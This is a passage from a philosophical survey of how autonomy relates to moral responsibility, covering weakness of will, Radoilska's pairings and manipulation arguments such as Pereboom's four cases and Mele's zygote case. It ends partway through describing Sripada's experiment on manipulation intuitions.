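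One could also reject the second premise by holding that autonomy requires only the capacity to act on one's values. On this view the teacher governed herself, though badly, because she could have put the novel down. Jada Strabbing, whose work Radoilska discusses, argues similarly about responsibility that a weak-willed act can belong to an agent who has the capacity to act in accordance with her practical identity but does not use it. If the same is true of autonomy, weakness of will does not show that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. Fischer's argument therefore depends on the claim that acting autonomously requires using the capacity to follow one's own judgement, and not only having it.

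Fischer thinks philosophers have overlooked the difference between autonomy and responsibility because of "mission creep". In 1971 Frankfurt was looking for the kind of freedom that moral responsibility requires. He later began to describe what he had found as a person's true self, which sounds more like autonomy. Meanwhile, Watson and others objected that free action must accord with the agent's values. As a claim about responsibility, this wrongly excuses the weak-willed, but it may be right about autonomy.

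Fischer adds that weakness of will does not threaten Frankfurt's original account, because it is less obvious that someone can act freely against a second-order volition, which need not rest on any judgement. Arpaly's example of a teacher suggests otherwise. The teacher wants to be moved by her desire to prepare the class, but a different desire moves her. She would seem no less free, and no less to blame, if that second-order volition were a mere whim.

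### Evidence that autonomy requires responsibility

Fischer also says that an autonomous agent must be morally responsible, but he does not argue for this claim separately. Knutzen offers four pieces of evidence for it.

We esteem or disesteem people for how they use their autonomy. When we admire someone for retraining as a midwife at fifty, we give her credit for the choice, which we don't do when we admire her good looks.

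The second piece of evidence concerns paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Stopping him is easier to justify than stopping a man who knows the danger. Knutzen attributes this difference to the first man being less responsible for his choice. If paternalism is wrong partly because it violates autonomy, and the case against it weakens as responsibility decreases, the simplest explanation is that autonomy involves responsibility.

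Knutzen also points out that a lack of options seems to reduce both autonomy and responsibility. Joseph Raz described a man who has fallen into a pit and can decide only things like when to sleep. We might have thought less of him if he used to waste his talents on video games, but it would be absurd to think less of him for his unambitious choices in the pit.

Philosophers often say that autonomous people author their own lives. An author both causes her book and is responsible for it, so the metaphor seems to assume that autonomous people are responsible for how they live.

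The evidence about options and paternalism is weaker than it looks. Having few options could reduce autonomy and responsibility separately, without either implying the other. The man on the bridge presumably does not want to fall into the river, so stopping him helps him to do what he wants. That would explain why stopping him is easier to justify, whether or not he is responsible for his choice. Knutzen accepts that there are other explanations of what is wrong with paternalism, but says he is betting that they are incomplete.

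The point about esteem is more persuasive, but it concerns a broad kind of responsibility. A person can deserve credit or criticism for how she manages her health, her money or her career, even when nobody has a moral complaint. Knutzen deliberately leaves open how this relates to moral praise and blame. His evidence could show that autonomous people are responsible for how well they run their lives, without showing that they are all morally responsible.

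### Global autonomy, knowledge and control

Oshana argues in *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy* (2002) that philosophers link the two concepts because they confuse local autonomy (acting autonomously on a particular occasion) with global autonomy (being an autonomous person). Someone can have local autonomy without global autonomy. Being responsible for an act seems closely tied to performing it autonomously, but philosophers move from this to the claim that a responsible agent must be an autonomous person.

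A man who lets a religious leader decide where he lives, what work he does and whom he marries is not autonomous on Oshana's theory. But if he steals a neighbour's bicycle entirely on his own initiative, he seems responsible for the theft. In a passage that Radoilska quotes, Oshana says that we can still consider a submissive person "a competent subject of moral address", provided that his submission has not left him socially incapacitated or unable to grasp the facts.

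This is a good reason to deny that responsibility for an act requires global autonomy. It does not show that responsibility can exist without local autonomy, since the man may have stolen the bicycle autonomously. To show that, we would need a case such as Fischer's weak-willed agent.

Oshana also thinks that autonomy and responsibility require different kinds of rationality. As Radoilska explains, autonomy on this view requires instrumental rationality, the ability to keep one's plans consistent and find suitable means to one's ends. Responsibility requires the ability to appreciate that moral considerations give one authoritative reasons to act. A person may have either ability without the other. If Oshana is right, someone could run his life capably and yet not be responsible for wronging people, because he could not understand what was wrong with it. Knutzen would reply that autonomy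 also requires the capacity to recognise genuine reasons.

McKenna reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what each concept requires in the way of knowledge and control. He defends two theses:

- The knowledge condition for autonomy requires less than the one for moral responsibility. If so, someone could meet every condition for autonomy and still lack the knowledge that responsibility requires.
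- The control condition for autonomy requires more than the one for moral responsibility. If so, someone could meet every condition for responsibility and still lack the control that autonomy requires.

Each thesis is meant to block one of the two implications, so McKenna needs both. If he established only the thesis about control, it would still be possible that every autonomous agent is responsible, as Fischer holds.

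The thesis about knowledge does not allow for an autonomous agent who lacks responsibility if the extra control that autonomy requires brings with it the knowledge that responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, hold that guidance control includes recognising some moral reasons. If autonomy requires all of that control and more, every autonomous agent already recognises some moral reasons. So McKenna's argument works best if understanding morality is part of the knowledge condition for responsibility, and not part of control.

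McKenna claims only that neither concept implies the other "on one reasonable account of autonomy", so another account could give a different result. Ordinary judgements may not help us much in choosing an account, because "autonomous agency" is almost entirely a philosophers' term, as McKenna remarks in a passage quoted in Manuel Vargas's review of the collection containing the chapter. Sunday papers often report on who is responsible for what, but almost never discuss whether someone's conduct was autonomous.

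### Velleman's quarrel and Arpaly's challenge

Arpaly directs her challenge at theories on which people act autonomously much less often than they act responsibly. On Laura Ekstrom's theory, for instance, a person acts autonomously only on motives that she has assessed in light of her conception of the good, that she formed without coercion, and that fit with her other attitudes. Raskolnikov, the tormented murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, probably fails this test, but he is surely responsible for the murder. Ekstrom agrees that her theory would not work as a theory of responsibility. Arpaly argues that such theorists have to defend a connection between autonomy and responsibility, and cannot simply assume, as many do, that autonomy makes people responsible.

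David Velleman describes a quarrel that may be a case of responsibility without autonomy. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that his grievances had been building up for weeks and had hardened, without his noticing, into a decision to end the friendship. Velleman thinks that the man did not really make this decision or carry it out. As the man might put it, "it was my resentment speaking, not I". Yet he seems blameworthy for his rudeness.

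Velleman answers that people have a duty to watch for intentions they have not considered, and to prevent those intentions from taking over. The man is to blame for failing to watch his resentment, and that failure was autonomous. This explanation resembles tracing a drunk driver's responsibility back to his decision to drink. If it always worked, all responsibility would ultimately depend on something a person did, or failed to do, autonomously.

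Arpaly agrees that the explanation sometimes works. If the man knew that strong coffee made him irritable and drank a large espresso before the meeting, his fault may have been carelessness. But she raises several objections to extending it to every case.

Vigilance may not have been possible. Perhaps the man had never felt such anger before, and was already shouting when he noticed it. Or he may have taken every precaution he could and failed anyway. Arpaly says that we often blame people in such cases. A defender of Velleman could answer that we should stop, or at least blame them less. That answer is somewhat persuasive if the man had no warning.

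Perhaps he is to blame for having let himself become so bad-tempered, rather than for a lack of vigilance at the time. Arpaly replies that people seldom shape their characters knowingly. A man may take a political job even though he expects it to corrupt him, but most people cannot predict how a job, a marriage or a circle of friends will change them. The same difficulty arises in tracing responsibility for character traits back to earlier choices.

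Some motives also seem blameworthy in themselves. Arpaly contrasts a hungry person who could not resist eating a friend's chocolate with a sadist who could not resist hurting someone. The hungry person may need to apologise only for a lapse of self-control. The sadist is to blame for what moved him, even if he has tried hard to get rid of his sadism. She adds that his being blameworthy does not mean others ought to blame him, since doing so may be cruel or make it harder for him to improve.

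Her most effective objection concerns praise. Suppose the man's grievances had built up because his friend was behaving more and more immorally. Breaking with the friend might then deserve praise, even if it took the man by surprise. A duty of vigilance cannot explain the praise, because if he had kept better watch on his resentment, he would not have broken with his friend.

Huckleberry Finn is a more famous example. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes it is his duty to turn Jim in, but when he has the chance, he finds he cannot. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral praise. According to a review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she holds that he responds to the right moral reasons, although he cannot recognise them as moral reasons. Philosophers call cases like Huck's "inverse akrasia", meaning weakness of will that leads someone to do the right thing.

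If Arpaly is right, Huck is responsible for an act that goes against his best judgement. Whether the act is autonomous depends on the theory of autonomy. It may express what he cares about most, which would make it authentic on some theories. Arpaly accepts this, as Radoilska reports, but denies that such people govern themselves. She writes that they do not control themselves and that, "on the contrary, their selves control them". Huck is therefore a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires self-control, but not to the claim that it requires authenticity.

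Critics dispute Arpaly's account of what moves Huck. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) shares her suspicion of standard theories of autonomy, but argues that she confuses unwitting responsiveness to moral reasons with an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. On that reading, Huck may be less divided from his principles than he thinks. One could also hold that he is merely fond of Jim and has not earned moral praise, though he is not to blame for his false belief about his duty. To defend her view, Arpaly has to show that he responds to something like Jim's humanity. If he would have turned in any stranger for a reward, he would be a much weaker example.

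### Four agents

The following agents show which combinations of autonomy and responsibility are in dispute. The table gives the verdict that someone who thinks neither concept implies the other would probably reach.

| Agent | Autonomous? | Morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| A baker thinks it over and decides to repay a supplier who has forgotten a debt | Yes | Yes |
| A student plays games all evening against his better judgement and lets down his partner on a joint project | Not in this act | Yes |
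| A swindler runs his life by values he has examined, but cannot grasp moral reasons | Yes | No |
| A dog chews up a child's favourite toy | No | No |

Few people would dispute the verdict on the baker, except those who, like Pereboom, deny that anyone deserves praise or blame in the usual sense.

The verdict on the student depends on both of Fischer's premises. If the capacity to follow his own judgement is enough for autonomy, he acted autonomously. If Velleman's strategy works, the student is to blame only for an earlier autonomous failure, such as not giving his console to a flatmate. The student's case is still strong, because most people would hold him responsible for the evening itself without first asking what precautions he could have taken.

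The swindler is the most disputed case. He plans well, keeps his resolutions and reconsiders his values when new evidence warrants it. He knows which acts other people call wrong, but he does not see why another person's pain is a reason not to do something. Oshana allows that such a person may govern himself. Fischer and Ravizza would not hold him responsible, because he does not recognise moral reasons. Fischer's later view, that autonomy requires moral responsibility, then implies that the swindler is not autonomous either. That is hard to accept if autonomy means being guided by one's own values, since his values do guide him.

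Knutzen compares people who cannot recognise reasons to blindfolded dart throwers, who cannot earn credit or criticism for where their darts land. But the swindler is blind only to moral reasons. He can see that a risky investment is foolish, and may deserve criticism for making one. Knutzen could therefore say that the swindler is autonomous and responsible in managing his own affairs, but neither in his dealings with his victims.

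Whether the swindler is responsible also depends on the kind of moral responsibility at issue. The frauds express his values, so they are attributable to him. But he may not be accountable for them, because it may be unfair to demand that he respond to reasons he cannot understand. The strongest case for autonomy without responsibility is therefore a case of autonomy without accountability.

Nobody thinks a dog is to blame for chewing someone's favourite toy. One explanation is that the dog lacks autonomy, perhaps because it has no desires about its own desires. Arpaly suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the dog does not understand "mine" or "favourite" and so cannot respond to the reasons against chewing the toy. We do not need a theory of autonomy to explain this, just as we do not need one to explain why dogs do not appreciate Mahler. Second-order desires may be unique to humans,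 but so are many abilities that have nothing to do with responsibility, such as reading novels.

If Arpaly's explanation of why the dog is not to blame is correct, it also applies to the swindler's accountability. He understands far more than the dog, but he too lacks the understanding that would make it fair to blame him.

### Radoilska's three pairings

Radoilska thinks that both sides of the debate treat autonomy and responsibility as more unified than they are. She distinguishes three conceptions of each and pairs them:

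- Self-governance and accountability both concern what an agent actively does.
- Authenticity and attributability both concern the kind of person the agent is.
- Relational autonomy and answerability both concern the agent's standing among other people.

She holds that the members of each pair largely apply to the same things, but that we ascribe them for different purposes. On Ben Colburn's theory, for example, self-governance and accountability both come from voluntary choice. An autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision, and by choosing voluntarily she also becomes responsible for the consequences.

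A person can be responsible for a choice that nobody else is entitled to question. For example, a competent patient may refuse treatment without giving anyone a reason. The refusal is still hers, and if she later regrets it she cannot reasonably blame her doctors for respecting it. Autonomy and responsibility can seem to conflict in such cases because we sometimes call a choice autonomous to say that the agent does not have to account for it.

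The other two pairs match less closely. Paul Katsafanas discusses someone who discovers that his irascibility has been determining his choices, whatever he thought about the reasons for them. He can no longer see himself as acting on good reasons, and Katsafanas concludes that he is not autonomous in those choices. His outbursts may still be attributable to him, since they show what kind of person he is. Radoilska brings autonomy and attributability closer by connecting such outbursts to what the person values, but this does not make them authentic if authenticity requires shaping one's character to fit one's ideals.

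Andrea Westlund makes answerability central to autonomy. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she explains that the idea of "owning" a motive interests her because it suggests that one is responsible or answerable for the motive, not that it comes from a "true" self. A chapter called *Answerability* defends a relational theory against her, arguing that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy. The case of the dominated wife supports this objection. She can answer for her spiteful lie, and her neighbour may fairly ask her to, although her husband still has the power to decide how she lives.

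Radoilska's discussion of poverty shows why the third pair matters in practice. Jeanette Kennett and Jessica Wolfendale point out that self-control benefits people only when their efforts reliably lead to what they want. Someone with barely enough to live on cannot save her way out of poverty. Outsiders may see her spending and blame her for a lack of self-control, mistaking an effect of her situation for its cause. Radoilska argues that holding someone responsible is itself an act that others may criticise, so the woman can challenge those who blame her. Radoilska does not conclude that we should stop asking people to answer for themselves.

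Radoilska concludes that rationality and control "always work in tandem" as criteria for autonomy and responsibility, rather than independently. What counts as adequate control depends on what we think it is rational to do, and vice versa. The woman on the breadline would have too little self-control if rationality required poor people to make up for their disadvantages with extra self-control. But if rationality requires only that her conduct make sense in her circumstances, she may have no less self-control than anyone else.

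This is a useful warning against measuring control first and considering reasons afterwards, but it does not refute McKenna, because two things can affect each other and still vary separately. The swindler can have as much self-control as an honest man while understanding much less about morality.

In *Freedom from Autonomy*, Brian O'Connor (2020) objects to neo-Kantian theories that build accountability into autonomy itself. On his reading, they give autonomy a "quasi-juridical" character by combining it with responsibility. He argues that several conceptions of autonomy do without accountability, and that requiring it would damage them. He also argues that neo-Kantians cannot show that giving reasons for one's beliefs and actions makes one freer. Finally, he objects that the demand for reasons takes no account of people's personal outlooks, because its aim is social agreement.

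Suppose a woman gives up a secure job to paint and cannot explain why in terms her family would accept. If she had to justify the decision to them to count as autonomous, she might choose whatever was easiest to defend, and her life would be less her own. This supports O'Connor against anyone who thinks autonomy requires successfully exchanging reasons with others. It has less force against Westlund, who requires only that a person be prepared to answer for herself, and less still against Fischer, since the painter can be a fitting target of praise or blame for leaving her job even if she never explains herself to anyone.

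## Whether an agent controlled by another can be autonomous or responsible

The swindler and the weak-willed student act on motives that nobody chose for them. If someone had chosen their motives, it would be harder to say whether they governed themselves or deserved blame, because each would be doing both what he wanted and what someone else wanted him to do.

Robert Kane, a libertarian, distinguishes two ways of controlling people. In constraining control, the controller forces or coerces them to act against their will. In covert non-constraining control, he manipulates them into doing what he wants while they feel that they have made up their own minds. As McKenna explains in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Kane illustrates covert control with *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose planners condition its members from childhood. The members can do whatever they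 want, because the planners have taught them to want only what they can have.

Compatibilists who explain unfreedom as compulsion can account for constraining control, but covert control raises the same difficulty for them as indoctrination. Kane thinks most people will regard the victims of either as unfree. He admits, in a passage that Sripada (2011) quotes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, that one can say little to someone who insists that covert control takes away no significant freedom.

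Richard Taylor had described a cruder kind of manipulation in 1963. A physiologist wires a man to an instrument whose buttons give him volitions, such as the volition to raise his hand or to kick. The physiologist puts a rifle in the man's hands, aims it at a passer-by, and presses the button that makes him want to squeeze the trigger. Nothing stops the man from acting on his volitions, so he meets the simplest compatibilist condition for acting freely, but Taylor calls him a puppet.

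### The manipulation argument

Later compatibilist accounts exclude Taylor's puppet, because a volition that appears at the press of a button does not come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Incompatibilists have therefore devised manipulated agents who meet the stricter conditions too. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, sets out the argument that such agents support, which runs roughly as follows:

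1. An agent whom someone manipulates in a certain way into an action is not morally responsible for it.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes this agent from one whom ordinary causes determine to act.
3. So the agent whom ordinary causes determine is not morally responsible, even if she meets the compatibilist conditions.
4. If compatibilism is true, she is morally responsible when she meets those conditions.
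5. So compatibilism is false.

The argument needs an example to support its first premise. The case of Beth, whose values the dean's brainwashers replaced with Ann's, is not a problem for compatibilists who accept Mele's condition about history, because that condition already implies that she is not responsible.

Derk Pereboom's four cases concern Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. As Buckareff (2025) explains in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Plum meets four compatibilist conditions in every case. His action flows from his character without constraint, and the desire that moves him is one he wants to be moved by. His deliberation is moderately reasons-responsive, and he can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning varies:

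1. Neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without this he would not have killed her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene afterwards.
3. Rigorous training at home and in his community made Plum reason in this way.
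4. Plum is an ordinary human being in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He also holds that no difference between one case and the next is a principled reason to hold Plum responsible in one but not the other. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case. Pereboom's explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision in all four cases. He does not think it matters that some of these factors are other people. He says Plum would still not be responsible if a machine with no designer came into existence by chance and did the neuroscientists' work.

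Mele's zygote case needs only one step. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe to arrange the atoms of a zygote in a woman called Mary so that it will bring the event about. The zygote grows into Ernie, an ideally self-controlled man. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally, judges a certain action best, and performs it, and the event follows. Diana does not replace any values Ernie already had, and she never interferes with him again. Blind natural causes could have arranged the same atoms in the same way, and his life would have gone exactly the same way.

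Both arguments concern a demanding kind of responsibility. In Pereboom's sense, as McKenna explains, a blameworthy person deserves blame just because of what she did, not because blaming her would have good effects or because people have agreed to rules that permit it. So a compatibilist does not answer Pereboom by pointing out that locking Plum up might be useful.

### Accepting that the agent is responsible

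Philosophers who give a "hard-line" reply reject the first premise and hold that the manipulated agent may be responsible. Those who give a "soft-line" reply reject the second premise and say that the manipulated agent differs in some relevant way from an agent determined by ordinary causes.

McKenna takes the hard line against Pereboom and thinks the soft line is ill-advised. One reason, which Matheson also mentions, is that incompatibilists can usually amend their examples. If a compatibilist says that Plum is not responsible because he fails to meet some further condition, the incompatibilist can describe neuroscientists who make him meet it.

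In 1975, Frankfurt took a hard line on some cases in which a devil or neurologist controls a person. He held that the person is not free if the controller keeps intervening in the person's mind. But if the controller gives the person a stable character and then leaves it alone, or nearly so, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the person may act freely and be morally responsible. On this view, Ernie may be responsible, and so may Plum in the second case. Whether Plum is responsible in the first case would depend on how often the neuroscientists press their button.

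Anyone who accepts that no difference between Pereboom's cases affects whether Plum is responsible can also argue in reverse, from the claim that he is responsible in the fourth case to the conclusion that he is responsible in the first. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who is already confident that ordinary people would be responsible in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists often address it instead to readers who have a view about the manipulated agent but are undecided about whether determinism rules out responsibility.

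Even so, as Garnett (2015) points out in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, the hard line requires accepting that someone may act freely and responsibly even though a sinister manipulator has infallibly engineered the action down to its tiniest details. People may be reluctant to accept this partly because they don't want to excuse the manipulator, but the hard line does not excuse her. If Ernie's action is a murder, Diana planned it and set it in motion, so she can be fully to blame whether or not Ernie is also to blame. This makes it easier to accept that Ernie is responsible, but it helps less with Plum in the first case, where the neuroscientists changed how he would reason just before he decided.

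### Whether Plum acts at all

Buckareff takes a soft line on that first case. He argues that Plum lacks intentional agency as well as freedom, so his supposed decision is not something he does.

The argument starts from deviant causal chains. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the motor impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but many philosophers deny that he acts intentionally, because it was up to someone else whether and how his body moved. John Bishop called such a chain "heteromesial" because it runs from the agent's intention to the matching behaviour through a second agent's intentional actions.

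Buckareff finds the same structure in Plum's case. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists then ensure that the process ends with an intention to kill her. According to Buckareff, an exercise of intentional agency must begin with an intention that the agent himself forms in response to reasons, and the agent must guide the process until he has carried that intention out. Plum meets the first requirement but not the second. An ordinary man in a deterministic world can meet both, and Buckareff takes this to be the relevant difference between the two men. The difference doesn't depend on determinism, because Plum would still not have guided the process if the neuroscientists had only made the decision likely.

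A device implanted by someone else need not undermine agency in this way. A surgeon might implant a device that replaces damaged pathways in Plum's brain and lets him decide for himself. Buckareff treats this device as part of Plum because it helps him carry out his own intention and does not steer him towards anyone else's goal.

Pereboom had anticipated this kind of complaint. He observed that brief outside influences often leave agency intact. For example, news that the home team has lost can make a fan more selfish for a while, but he is still an agent. Buckareff answers that the fan is responding to his surroundings, and nobody is guiding his deliberation towards a chosen result.

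This answer identifies a real difference, but it may not be the difference between acting and not acting. In Buckareff's version of the case, the neuroscientists direct the process once Plum has begun to decide. In Pereboom's, they press a button just before he starts, and he then does the reasoning himself. This is more like secretly giving him a drug that makes him selfish for an hour than like moving his limbs for him. If someone drugged a man like this and he then cheated his sister out of her inheritance, it would be natural to say that he did so intentionally, and to ask how far the drug excused him.

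Buckareff does not extend his argument to Plum's other cases or to Ernie. He concedes that Pereboom could begin with the second case, but suspects that the four-case argument gets most of its force from the first.

### A ban on covert control

A broader soft-line reply holds that manipulated agents are not responsible because another agent covertly controls them. In 1987 William Lycan wrote that we object in these cases to the victim being "the puppet of another person". He suggested adding to the compatibilist account the condition that nobody covertly controls the agent, though he admitted that this seemed somewhat ad hoc.

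Matheson agrees with Lycan that covert control of the victim herself, rather than interference with her brain, seems to prompt our judgement. Suppose neuroscientists secretly remove a few of Beth's childhood memories, and she later sends someone a rude email. She still seems responsible for the email, even though they interfered with her brain.

Matheson nevertheless rejects Lycan's condition. A condition on responsibility should have some support besides producing the desired verdict on awkward examples, and he thinks this one has none. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers proposed a related condition, which forbids bypassing the agent's capacities for control. They argued that libertarians need it as much as compatibilists do, so nobody can accuse compatibilists of inventing it for their own convenience. Matheson replies that the condition is unnecessary for philosophers who think moral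 responsibility is impossible because it would require people to create themselves. He concludes that its only purpose is to give everyone else the result they want.

That conclusion seems too quick. Philosophers who think nobody can be responsible don't need any further condition, however well supported, so the fact that they don't need this one does not show that it is ad hoc. The ban on bypassing also has some independent support, because it can explain why we might excuse someone whose values change after a stroke. A stroke can bypass a person's capacities without anyone controlling her, so the ban is not simply a version of the ban on covert control, contrary to what Matheson supposes. Diana, on the other hand, controls Ernie without bypassing any capacity that he already had.

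Matheson's second objection concerns forces without intentions, such as Pereboom's accidental machine or, in Gunnar Björnsson's example, parasites that change someone's psychology. If the victims of these forces are not responsible either, a condition that mentions only control by other agents does not cover them. Compatibilists could add that no mindless force may control the agent, but Matheson thinks this would be patently ad hoc.

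He still maintains that covert control explains our judgements about the machine and the parasites. For this, he has to use "control" broadly enough to cover forces that have no aims, as when people say that a process controls the heart rate. This broad use makes it hard to distinguish manipulation from determinism. On Dennett's definition, a parasite with no aim for its host changes her but does not control her, and the same is true of the remote past. If the parasite controls her in some wider sense, we need to know why the past and the laws of nature do not control everyone in that sense.

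### Ernie and Lenny

Matheson also compares Ernie with Lenny, who grows from an exactly similar zygote. Lenny's designer made the zygote on purpose but had no idea what kind of person would develop from it or what he would do. Thirty years later, Lenny does just what Ernie does. Matheson sees no clear reason to deny that Lenny is responsible. He concludes that Ernie's problem is that Diana covertly controls him, not that someone designed him, since someone designed Lenny too. Diana controls Ernie because she designed him knowing what would follow.

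This fits the distinction between causing something and controlling it. Diana cannot correct Ernie's course once he exists, but she can predict it, so she controls the result by what she does beforehand, as the markswoman does. Lenny's designer causes what Lenny does but does not control it.

The comparison is harder to accept as an account of responsibility, because Ernie and Lenny have the same character and reasons and deliberate in the same way. If only Lenny is responsible, then whether a man deserves blame can depend on what someone else knew thirty years earlier, even though her knowledge makes no difference to his life. A hard-liner can instead argue that because Lenny is responsible, Ernie must be too.

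Several philosophers, including Stephen Kearns, Matt King and Markus Schlosser, appeal to covert control without making its absence a condition on responsibility. They argue that if we judge Beth not responsible because someone covertly controls her, we have no grounds for extending the judgement to a woman with the same psychology whom ordinary causes determine. Matheson accepts that this defeats the manipulation argument. But he still infers that compatibilism is false, solely because Ernie appears to be a counterexample to every plausible set of compatibilist conditions proposed so far.

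Mele had already objected to this kind of inference, arguing that someone might still propose better conditions. Matheson replies that defenders of any refuted theory could say the same, so counterexamples would never refute anything. He is right that compatibilists need some answer about Ernie, but his own diagnosis weakens the inference. If Ernie is not responsible because Diana covertly controls him, and most people in a deterministic world are not covertly controlled, then the case gives no reason to think that determinism takes away their responsibility.

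### King's dilemma

King considers two ways an incompatibilist could defend the premise that the manipulated agent is not responsible. The first is to point to something special about manipulation, but then the agent differs from people determined by ordinary causes, and the second premise is false. The second is to say that the agent is not the source of his action in the way that responsibility requires. King objects that this assumes an incompatibilist view of what it is to be the source of an action, when the argument is supposed to establish incompatibilism.

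McKenna makes a similar complaint about a different argument. Some incompatibilists require that a responsible agent contribute something to her action for which no sufficient conditions ever existed independently of her. He thinks this requirement merely expresses the incompatibilist's intuition and so cannot support it. But he notes that Pereboom, who accepts a very similar requirement, uses the four cases to argue for it. Neal Tognazzini defends manipulation arguments in general along these lines, as Cyr reports in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. Tognazzini holds that the incompatibilist describes a manipulated agent, and reflection on the example gives the reader a reason to accept the requirement, so she does not assume anything about sources at the start. Whether this works depends on the reader's judgement about the example. Matheson objects to Tognazzini with the case of Lenny,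 who seems responsible even though he is no more the source of his actions than Ernie is.

The incompatibilist could also leave the premise undefended and rely on its being intuitive. King answers this with a parallel argument, based on Kane's example of a businesswoman who sees a mugging on her way to an important meeting. She is torn between helping and hurrying on, and nothing determines which she will do. King supposes that brainwashers have implanted both of the competing motives, and argues:

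1. The manipulated businesswoman is not responsible for acting on her implanted motives, although she meets incompatibilist conditions on responsibility.
2. Her action does not differ from those of ordinary people in a world without determinism.
3. So incompatibilist conditions are insufficient, and incompatibilism is false.

King says that if intuition alone can support the premise about Beth or Plum, it can also support the premise about the businesswoman, and neither side wins.

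Cyr thinks an incompatibilist can rely on intuition without reaching this stalemate. Pereboom, who denies that we are responsible in any case, can agree that Kane's conditions are insufficient and remain an incompatibilist. This is correct, and it shows that King's conclusion does not follow.

Cyr also doubts that the businesswoman is a victim of manipulation in the relevant sense, since the brainwashers have given her two options without making either more likely. She also doesn't meet Kane's conditions. Kane requires her to have guidance control over each of her competing efforts. On Fischer and Ravizza's account of such control, she would first have to take responsibility, based on appropriate evidence, for the mechanisms that produce those efforts. Cyr revises the example so that the manipulators lead her to take this responsibility and stand ready to incapacitate her if she departs from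 their plan. He thinks she then meets Kane's conditions but is not responsible.

He still rejects the second premise of King's argument. Although ordinary people also begin with values they did not choose, in a world without determinism those values need not make any particular later action likely, and people can reflect on them and change them. By contrast, factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does, and the same is true of people in a deterministic world.

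The repaired example does suggest that some libertarians have the same problem as compatibilists. Garnett reaches a similar result from two principles that many libertarians accept:

- A choice can be free and responsible only if some motive has influenced it.
- An action can be free and responsible even if the agent's motives influenced it very strongly, as when self-interest, morality and inclination all favour it.

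The first principle implies that some motives are unchosen, as a child's first values are. A manipulator could therefore have supplied those motives, and by the second principle the motives could make an action extremely likely without making it unfree. So anyone who accepts both principles has to explain what is wrong with a case in which Diana can predict with very high probability, but not certainty, what Ernie will do.

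### What Diana's confidence shows

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Patrick Todd argues that manipulation can be evidence that an agent is unfree without being the cause of the unfreedom. He therefore rejects the assumption that manipulation must either make the agent unfree or be irrelevant. In his version of the zygote case, Diana wants Ernie to be torn between lying and telling the truth and to be free to do either, but she also wants him to lie. Todd argues that if it were really up to Ernie whether to lie, Diana should be worried, while he deliberates, that he might tell the truth. She is not worried, because she has arranged causes that guarantee the lie.

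Diana's calm is only a sign and does not make Ernie unfree. If she forgot whether she had calculated correctly, she would become nervous, but Ernie would be no freer than before.

Todd considers two objections. The first is that many theists believe God knows what people will freely do, so God, like Diana, need not be nervous. Todd replies that such a God has something like a crystal ball, whereas Diana knows the future only because she has fixed its causes. The second is that we often know what our friends will do without thinking them unfree. A man may be sure, for example, that his partner of twenty-five years will order vanilla ice cream. But she has a settled preference, whereas Todd has stipulated that Ernie is torn and that either choice would be in character.

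A compatibilist can answer that Diana knows only that Ernie will not tell the truth, not that he cannot. Todd thinks this answer overlooks part of the ordinary idea of freedom, that anyone who predicts a free and difficult choice risks being wrong. Readers who share that judgement have a reason to doubt that Ernie could have done otherwise. Todd gives little further argument to persuade anyone else, and he says that his argument is a bad one if the judgement is not shared.

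Even if the argument succeeds, it bears on responsibility only if responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise, which Fischer denies. Todd also thinks it plausible, though less evident, that Ernie is not responsible, because Diana scripted his whole life.

Matheson objects to Todd's general strategy. If we judge that Beth is not responsible because someone covertly controls her, and then learn that covert control does not remove responsibility, we seem to have lost our reason for that judgement. Todd could say that covert control is still evidence, but he would have to explain why. A high thermometer reading is evidence of fever only because fever raises the reading. Diana's calm is similarly linked to what it is supposed to indicate, because it comes from her knowledge of determining causes. It is much less clear what links scripting to the absence of responsibility if scripting does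 not itself remove responsibility.

### An experiment on what drives the intuition

Much depends on these judgements, so it matters what prompts them. Incompatibilists say that people notice the manipulated agent's lack of ultimate control. Many compatibilists say that people imagine the agent's ability to judge and choose has been damaged. Sripada tested the compatibilists' explanation in two studies with 360 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

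All 240 participants in the first study read about Bill, who thinks carefully, decides to kill Mrs White, a woman he hates, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. They also read about Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who wants Mrs White dead. Dr Z plans to take a baby from an orphanage and design its upbringing so that it will grow up to kill her, and similar plans have already worked on five other children. For half the participants, Dr Z carried out this plan on Bill. For the other half, another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance.

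Participants then rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. Three were about whether Bill acted of his own free will, was in control and was morally responsible. Three were about what Sripada calls corrupted information, such as whether Bill had false beliefs about Mrs White and no chance to correct them. The other three were about whether the killing conflicted with who Bill was "deep down".

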